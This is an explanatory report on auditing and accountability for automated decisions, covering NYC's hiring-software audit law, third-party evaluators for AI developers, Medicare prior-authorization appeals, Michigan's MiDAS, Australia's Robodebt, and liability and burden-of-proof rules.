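The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If a program selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.75. US employment regulators have a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law also does not require anyone to act on a disparity. An employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the program without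 breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

Compared with the Gujarat experiment, the employer keeps much more control.

| | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who controls access | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat, old rules** | The factory | The factory, at a negotiated price | The factory, which knows the visit dates | Nobody: the report goes to the factory and the regulator |
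| **Gujarat, new rules** | Researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed fee | The factory, except for unannounced back-checks | Nobody: the report goes to the factory and the regulator |
| **Local Law 144** | The employer | The employer | The employer and the software's vendor | The employer, which posts a summary on its website |

The law requires an independent auditor, meaning one with no financial stake in the company or the outcome, though the auditor may still hope for repeat business. Most employers lease their software, and *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors usually cannot examine the vendor's model and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the rules also don't specify how auditors get access, what evidence they should collect, or whether they should examine only the software or the whole hiring process.

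Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer therefore needs an audit if it gives a program's score 51% of the weight and an interview 49%, but not if it weighs the two equally, although the program may reject almost the same people in both cases.

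For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since they might not use such software or might have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The study's title refers to outsiders' resulting inability to tell how many employers are breaking the law.

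Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean that the software treats groups fairly, or that employers with worse results kept them private. Withholding a bad result can save an employer money, because a discrimination case can cost more than the fine, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Applicants also cannot assume that an employer without a published audit had a bad result, because employers that use no software don't publish audits either.

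Enforcement has also been weak. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city department responsible for the law had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also called the city's hotline with questions about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Since the law relies on complaints and calls may not reach the department, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

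The comptroller's review checked the regulator's work, much as the back-checks tested the work of Gujarat's auditors, and the city department neither chose nor paid the examiner. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, and plans to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software where appropriate. That could help it challenge doubtful claims about scope, but employers still decide first whether they need an audit.

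### Companies that develop AI models

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. They lose income if a bad result delays the release, so they have the same conflict of interest as a factory that measures its own emissions.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to accepting third-party evaluators who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor for each company but is voluntary and legally unenforceable. In state legislation, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors.

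The greatest potential advantage of embedded evaluators is access. Someone who works alongside the developers can see failed tests and changes made after earlier tests. Boeing, for example, extended MCAS after describing it to regulators. An annual auditor may arrive months after a release. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, and is most likely to want to do so when the evaluator has found something that would cost the company money.

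A company that voluntarily promises to be evaluated chooses its own evaluator unless it agrees to give up that choice. A registry can exclude unqualified or dishonest auditors, but a company could still pick the most lenient auditor on it. Gujarat's old system had certified auditors and a compulsory annual audit, yet 29% of its readings were false passes. Illinois and California would therefore need to decide who assigns the auditor, as well as how often audits take place and who may carry them out.

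An evaluator who depends on a developer for most of its income can hardly afford to lose the contract, even if nobody mentions this. Developers could instead pay into a fund, from which a regulator or another outside body would pay evaluators at fixed rates. Factories in Gujarat now pay a fixed amount for audits.

An evaluator with excellent access may still be unable to warn anyone if the company controls publication. Some findings, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard, should stay private for a time. A workable agreement could let the company ask for specific passages to be removed but leave the evaluator free to publish the overall conclusion and tell a regulator everything. It should also require the company to announce when an evaluator leaves or loses access, since otherwise the public would not know that a promise had lapsed.

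### Cost, secrecy and the supply of auditors

Companies object that independent audits are expensive. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's total cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at about $7,300, but they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. A software audit would cost roughly $40,000 if two doctors each reviewed 400 randomly chosen refusals and were each paid $50 per file. That is less than 2% of the $2.4 million that a Medicare vendor would earn from 10,000 refusals in the earlier example. If about 10% of the refusals are wrong, the audit's estimate of the error rate would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

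The same sample would be a heavy burden for a small company, because the number of files needed hardly depends on how many decisions the company makes. Small companies that use the same software could share an audit of the model, but each would still need a cheaper check of its own threshold.

The objection about trade secrets is reasonable when an auditor also works for competitors, or when publication would reveal how to cheat the system. But an auditor can measure wrongful refusals from the files and decisions, without the source code, and can report changes in the threshold without publishing the settings. The court in the nH Predict case made a similar distinction when it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it oversaw the tool but not the code. For leased software, a payer or regulator with enough power could make auditor access a condition of the vendor's contract. New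 York City couldn't easily do this, because it has authority over local employers but not over vendors based elsewhere.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use once the fee covered the work. Higher fees could also attract more doctors to review insurance refusals, but it would take longer for them to increase the number of people who can test an advanced AI model, and some of those people may hope for a job with the company they are examining. Random assignment does little to help if only two or three organisations can do the work. An outside body could then choose among them and keep each in place for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for audits where it takes time to learn a client's business.

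Some critics fear that audits mainly protect companies from criticism. The worry is serious because a factory in Gujarat could show a certified report that it met every pollution limit while its chimney emissions exceeded them. An employer in New York can truthfully advertise an independent bias audit even if nobody has checked whether the software picks good workers or treats older applicants fairly. Back-checks make it harder to file false reports, and an accurate report is less misleading when what the audit left out is also published.

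An honest audit can estimate how many patients were wrongly refused and still leave most of them no better off. If 1,000 of a vendor's 10,000 refusals are wrong, checking a sample of 400 will find about 40 of the wrong ones. The vendor can reopen those cases, but finding the other 960 requires a wider review or a way for patients to challenge refusals.

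## Appeals, burden of proof and liability

Patients whom an audit misses have to challenge their refusals themselves. Accountability to these patients covers three duties for companies and agencies: giving reasons for a decision, correcting a wrong one, and paying for the harm it did. An organisation can perform one without the others. An insurer can explain a refusal clearly and never reconsider it. Carelon paid $13 million to settle the lawsuit over its fax machines without admitting fault. A vendor in Medicare's pilot loses its fee when a patient wins an appeal, but it does not compensate the patient for the wait.

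The duties still depend on each other. Caputo argues that people cannot contest or punish a government decision unless they understand it, although understanding it does not by itself hold anyone to account. He adds that they need to know which official or institution is responsible. A patient may learn from a letter which coverage rule she failed to meet and still not know whether to complain to the vendor, Medicare or her doctor.

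### What appeal figures reveal

Private Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part, so appeals changed about 9% of all refusals.

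This does not mean that four in five refusals were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, since a doctor who expects to lose has little reason to do the paperwork. KFF also points out that some first requests may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied, so the insurer may have been right to refuse them.

Out of every 1,000 refusals, people appealed against about 115 and got about 93 changed. The table counts all 93 as wrongful and shows how much the total number of wrongful refusals depends on the 885 that nobody appealed.

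| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrongful refusals per 1,000 | Share of wrongful refusals that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 100% |
| 10% | 181 | 51% |
| 50% | 535 | 17% |
| 80.7% | 807 | 11.5% |

Every row is consistent with KFF's figures. To find out which is closest to the truth, a regulator would have to ask independent doctors to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

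In the earlier model of the refusal threshold, the probability in the last column determines how large a penalty has to be. Even in the first row the deterrent is weak, because an insurer that loses an appeal usually only has to pay for the treatment it should have approved, and it keeps the savings from the other 91% of refusals.

A high reversal rate can also be a good sign. In Medicare Advantage, the first appeal goes to the insurer itself, and an outside body reviews the case only if the insurer upholds its refusal. KFF found that first appeals succeeded 95.5% of the time at Centene and 51.0% of the time at Kaiser. Centene may refuse more carelessly, or it may be more willing to admit mistakes. If a regulator penalised high reversal rates, an insurer could improve its figure by rejecting more appeals. (Only 1.6% of Kaiser's refusals led to an appeal, so appeals changed fewer than one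 in a hundred of them, but Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals.)

In traditional Medicare, people appealed against 6.4% of refused requests in 2022, and 28.7% of their appeals succeeded. Its reviewers did not profit from refusals, but the gap between 28.7% and the private insurers' 80.7% may have other causes besides the insurers' financial interest. Traditional Medicare required approval for only a few kinds of service, and success rates varied widely among them, from 63.9% for medical equipment to 26.3% for ambulance journeys and 22.2% for outpatient procedures. People appealed against 19.6% of the ambulance refusals but only 1.5% of those for equipment, so ambulance cases strongly affect the overall success rate. Doctors could also correct and resubmit a refused request, which KFF's appeal figures would not show.

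### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Public bodies have also gained money from automated decisions that few people contested. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $52 million computer system that could find someone guilty of benefit fraud before any member of staff had looked at the case. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), relying on the claimants' allegations because the case had not yet gone to trial:

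1. The system compared what people had told the agency with their employers' wage records.
2. It spread each person's wages for a quarter evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost her job seemed to have earned $500 in all 13 weeks, including those in which she claimed benefits.
3. It sent her an online questionnaire, which asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to the money.
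4. If she did not reply within ten days, or gave an answer that counted against her, the system recorded a finding of fraud.
5. The agency demanded the money back with interest and a penalty, usually four times the disputed amount. If she did not appeal within 30 days, it could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

A person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The penalties and interest went into a fund for the agency's use. Press reports in 2016 said the fund had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million. As far as is known, no official received a share, so the conflict of interest resembled that of the mayor of Monroeville, where the fines he imposed supported the village's budget.

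The agency later reviewed its findings and reported in 2017 that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the system had made alone were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference does not measure exactly what the staff contributed, but their involvement plainly did not make the findings reliable. The review tested only for fraud, so some of the people it cleared may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. The 93% error rate often quoted in the press comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases.

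Many of the accused had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked the online accounts where the agency had sent its questions. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund, after the deadline for an appeal had passed. Bridge Michigan, a news site, reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed the large fines automatically.

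*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people would share a $20 million settlement, an average of about $6,700 each. *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024) reports that the agency had at first estimated that its fraud findings affected more than 40,000 people. One reason for the gap is that the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people had to give notice of a claim within six months of the state taking their money, and many had missed that deadline. The agency had separately refunded about $21 million by 2017.

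Michigan also faced a claim that it had collected money too early. The State of Michigan's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a $55 million fund for workers whom the agency had told to repay benefits before it dealt with their protests or appeals. A court preliminarily approved the settlement in April 2024.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used a similar method. Australian law based a person's benefit on what she earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed her earnings over longer periods. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) sets out how the scheme turned those records into debts:

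1. The system divided the earnings in the tax records evenly among the fortnights.
2. It compared these averages with the earnings the person had reported when she claimed.
3. If the averages suggested an overpayment, it sent her a letter asking her to confirm or update her income by a deadline.
4. If she sent too little evidence or none, the system assumed that the averages were right and issued a debt.
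5. The government could collect the debt from her tax refund or bank account, and add a penalty.

Suppose a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A casual worker is on one employer's payroll all year. She earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and claims the benefit only when she earns nothing.

| | What happened | What the system assumed |
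|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due for each fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due for all 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |

The system would demand A$5,850 from a woman who had reported everything correctly. The demand would have been right if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Income averaging therefore failed for people with irregular work, who are common among benefit claimants. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about this in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that" (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*).

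The motive for Robodebt was to reduce public spending. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported that the minister for social services had put the scheme forward as a budget measure. The government forecast that it would recover very large sums, and it eventually claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each.

There is no official error rate like Michigan's. In 2020 the government accepted that averaging alone could not establish a debt, so it cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised refunds. The decisions to raise those debts were all legally invalid, but some of the people may still have been overpaid, as the government argued in court when it tried to justify keeping some of the money.

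About 381,000 people, nearly nine in ten of those with such debts, had together paid about A$751 million. Many struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier. By May 2017, people who appealed had won about 29 tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. The government neither challenged these rulings in court nor stopped using the method, so each successful appeal corrected only one debt. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement in 2021, wrote that the government could have avoided much of the hardship if it had heeded the tribunal or appealed. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money that she said he did not owe.

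That settlement was worth A$112 million, in addition to the refunds. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), an average of about A$3,800 each. The lawyers administering the payments expect to start paying fixed amounts between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed amounts in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above what it had tried to collect.

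### Who has to prove the case

Both systems treated a failure to respond as evidence that the person owed money. Someone who had moved house, misunderstood the letter or lost their payslips got the same result as someone who owed the debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that Robodebt effectively reversed the burden of proof, although the department had the power to demand the missing records itself.

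A hypothetical case shows how much the burden of proof matters, even when the matching software stays the same. Suppose the software accuses 1,000 people, 300 of whom owe money and 700 of whom do not. If the accused have to disprove the debt, an innocent person has to receive the letter, understand it and find the right documents. If each step has an 80% chance of success, only about 51% of innocent people will manage all three, and the agency will wrongly charge about 342. Now suppose the agency has to get employers' records before it can issue a debt, and the records are missing for a fifth of the people. If the records it gets are accurate, it will charge none of the 700 innocent people but will fail to collect from 60 of the 300 debtors.

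The agency also has less reason to improve the software when the accused bear the burden of proof. When innocent people pay without protest, their payments add to the money the agency recovers and look like evidence that the system works. An agency that has to check the records before it can collect loses time and money on every false accusation, so it has a reason to make fewer of them.

An agency can reasonably ask people who claim public money to prove that they are entitled to it when they first apply, since the facts are recent and they know most about their own affairs. Asking them for proof is much less reasonable years later, when the agency wants the money back and can get the records more easily than they can. A fair rule would require whichever side can get a document more easily to produce it, and require the agency to show that a debt exists before it collects. An accusation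 of fraud should also require evidence that the person meant to deceive, which a difference between two sets of wage records does not provide.

A doctor who requests treatment has to supply the evidence for it, which makes sense because she holds the medical records. The law could still require a vendor to ask for a missing page before refusing a request, and treat the request as approved if the vendor misses its deadline. Vendors could then no longer gain by not responding, but careless doctors would get some invalid requests approved.

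Who has the money or the treatment during a dispute also matters. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state had to give people a hearing before cutting off their welfare payments, because someone with nothing to live on could not easily wait for one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that staff should not collect a debt while the person was disputing it, unless a law expressly allowed it. It also wanted the government to open the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts, bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and publish significant rulings from the first level of appeal. Publication would let people use earlier successful appeals when disputing the same kind of debt.

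### What a useful explanation contains

The worker in the earlier example could have found the mistake at once if the letter had told her that the system assumed she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. In the EU, people subject to an automated decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the EU's highest court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

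An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she might not pay. The agency gave her little information about the assessment, citing trade secrets. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if its records had not included an unpaid bill from 2021. If she had in fact paid that bill, she would know what to dispute.

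Under the court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much she can see. National law cannot exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance. This is a sensible compromise, but it can be slow, and few people will go to court over a €10 phone contract.

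The court requires an explanation of one person's result, which may not reveal a fault that affects everyone. A patient could learn that her request scored 0.42 and needed 0.50 without learning that the insurer had raised the threshold from 0.20 to save money. A refusal notice should therefore also give the threshold, the date it last changed and the main reason for the change. Publishing the threshold could help dishonest doctors adjust their requests to meet it, but a regulator could see the threshold's full history in confidence.

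### What a wrong decision costs the deployer

Giving reasons and allowing appeals does little to change a deployer's incentives if a wrong decision costs it no more than a right one. Under *fault-based liability*, the injured person has to show that the deployer was careless, while under *strict liability* she has to show only that its decision was wrong and harmed her. A *clawback* takes back what the deployer gained, and a penalty adds a charge that can exceed both the gain and the harm.

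Suppose an insurer could prevent 100 wrongful refusals by checking its system more carefully. Each refusal saves the insurer $1,000 and does $4,000 of harm to a patient. Ten of the 100 patients claim compensation, and five of them can prove that the insurer was careless.

| Rule | Payment per successful claim | Total that the insurer pays | What it still gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clawback | $1,000 | $10,000 | Gains $90,000 |
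| Fault-based liability | $5,000 | $25,000 | Gains $75,000 |
| Strict liability | $5,000 | $50,000 | Gains $50,000 |
| Strict liability with a penalty | $50,000 | $500,000 | Loses $400,000 |

The insurer loses as much as its patients do only under the last rule, because the payment in each successful claim makes up for the nine patients who never claim.

American law often limits what health insurers must pay for wrongly refusing to cover treatment. Juan Davila's doctor prescribed the painkiller Vioxx for his arthritis, but his employer's health plan, run by Aetna, would not pay for it until he had tried a cheaper drug. He said the cheaper drug caused a severe reaction that needed hospital treatment. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, prevented him from suing Aetna for damages under Texas law.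 ERISA lets members of such plans recover the benefit they should have received, but generally not compensation for injuries caused by the refusal. An insurer that loses such a case mainly pays what it would have owed anyway, and perhaps the patient's legal fees.

Fault-based liability gives a deployer a reason to test its systems and keep records that prove it was careful. But the evidence of carelessness is usually in the deployer's own files. When he approved the first Robodebt settlement, Justice Murphy doubted that the claimants could establish that the government owed them a duty of care, and thought it would be hard to prove that ministers and officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He thought the claim to recover wrongly collected money was much stronger, since it did not depend on what officials had known. The Royal Commission later uncovered more evidence, and the second settlement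 was worth over four times as much as the first.

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives another argument for strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that has met the legal standard of care does not pay for the harm it still causes, so it has no reason to do less of a harmful activity. Under strict liability it pays for that harm too. For example, an insurer might review nursing-home stays every three days instead of every week. Even if it does each review carefully, more reviews lead to more wrongful refusals, and under strict liability the insurer would pay for the extra ones.

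The argument against strict liability is that a deployer would pay even for mistakes nobody could reasonably have prevented. It might approve doubtful claims to avoid lawsuits, or stop covering people with complicated conditions. As in the earlier model, large penalties increase this risk if invalid claims often succeed.

The EU has adopted only part of this approach. Its new product liability rules make manufacturers, including software developers, strictly liable for injuries from defective products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. A court can presume a defect if a company refuses to obey a court order to hand over evidence. But the rules do not cover purely financial losses, so they would not help someone who lost a benefit or a loan. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

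Penalties need not depend on patients' complaints. In the earlier example, an audit found 40 wrongful refusals in a sample of 400, which gave an estimate of 1,000 among all the vendor's refusals. After such an audit, a regulator could charge the vendor for only 700, to allow for sampling error. At $4,000 each, that would come to $2.8 million. Medicare already does something similar with doctors. When its contractors find many errors in a sample of a doctor's bills, they can estimate the overpayment on all the bills and demand that sum. This method would deter a vendor even if no patient appealed, but the regulator would still have to find and compensate the patients who were wrongly refused.

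### Who takes the blame

Several organisations usually contribute to an automated decision, and each can say that another is responsible. SCHUFA, for instance, said that the lenders who bought its scores made the decisions. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, claiming that its hiring software discriminated by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and got none of them. Workday replied that it was not an employer and that its customers controlled the hiring. In July 2024 a federal judge let much of the case continue, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of their usual hiring work to Workday, which could make it their agent. She did not decide whether the software discriminated.

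A better rule would let the decision subject claim the full amount from the deployer, which could then recover a share from the vendor. The deployer chose the vendor and can require tests, access to records and insurance in their contract, while the person it refused can demand none of these. Without this rule, a deployer could hire a vendor with few assets, promise its customers that the vendor would pay, and leave them with nothing when the vendor went bankrupt. The vendor should also be directly liable when its software makes the same mistake for many deployers, since each deployer may see too few cases to notice.

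Blame can also fall on an individual employee. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology and its makers from blame.

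In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the backup driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had inadequately assessed the risks and supervised its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's argument does not excuse the driver, who was plainly at fault, but punishing her did not address Uber's part in the death.

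A clinician who signs refusals can be in the same position. UnitedHealth says its medical directors, not nH Predict, decide when to refuse care. If a refusal is wrong, a patient can complain about the doctor who signed it but cannot hold to account the managers who set the staff's targets. The company should therefore be liable first. A reviewer should be personally liable only if she had the time, information and authority to decide differently.

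The Robodebt Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not engage in corrupt conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of the two people it found had engaged in corrupt conduct to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions obtained during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.
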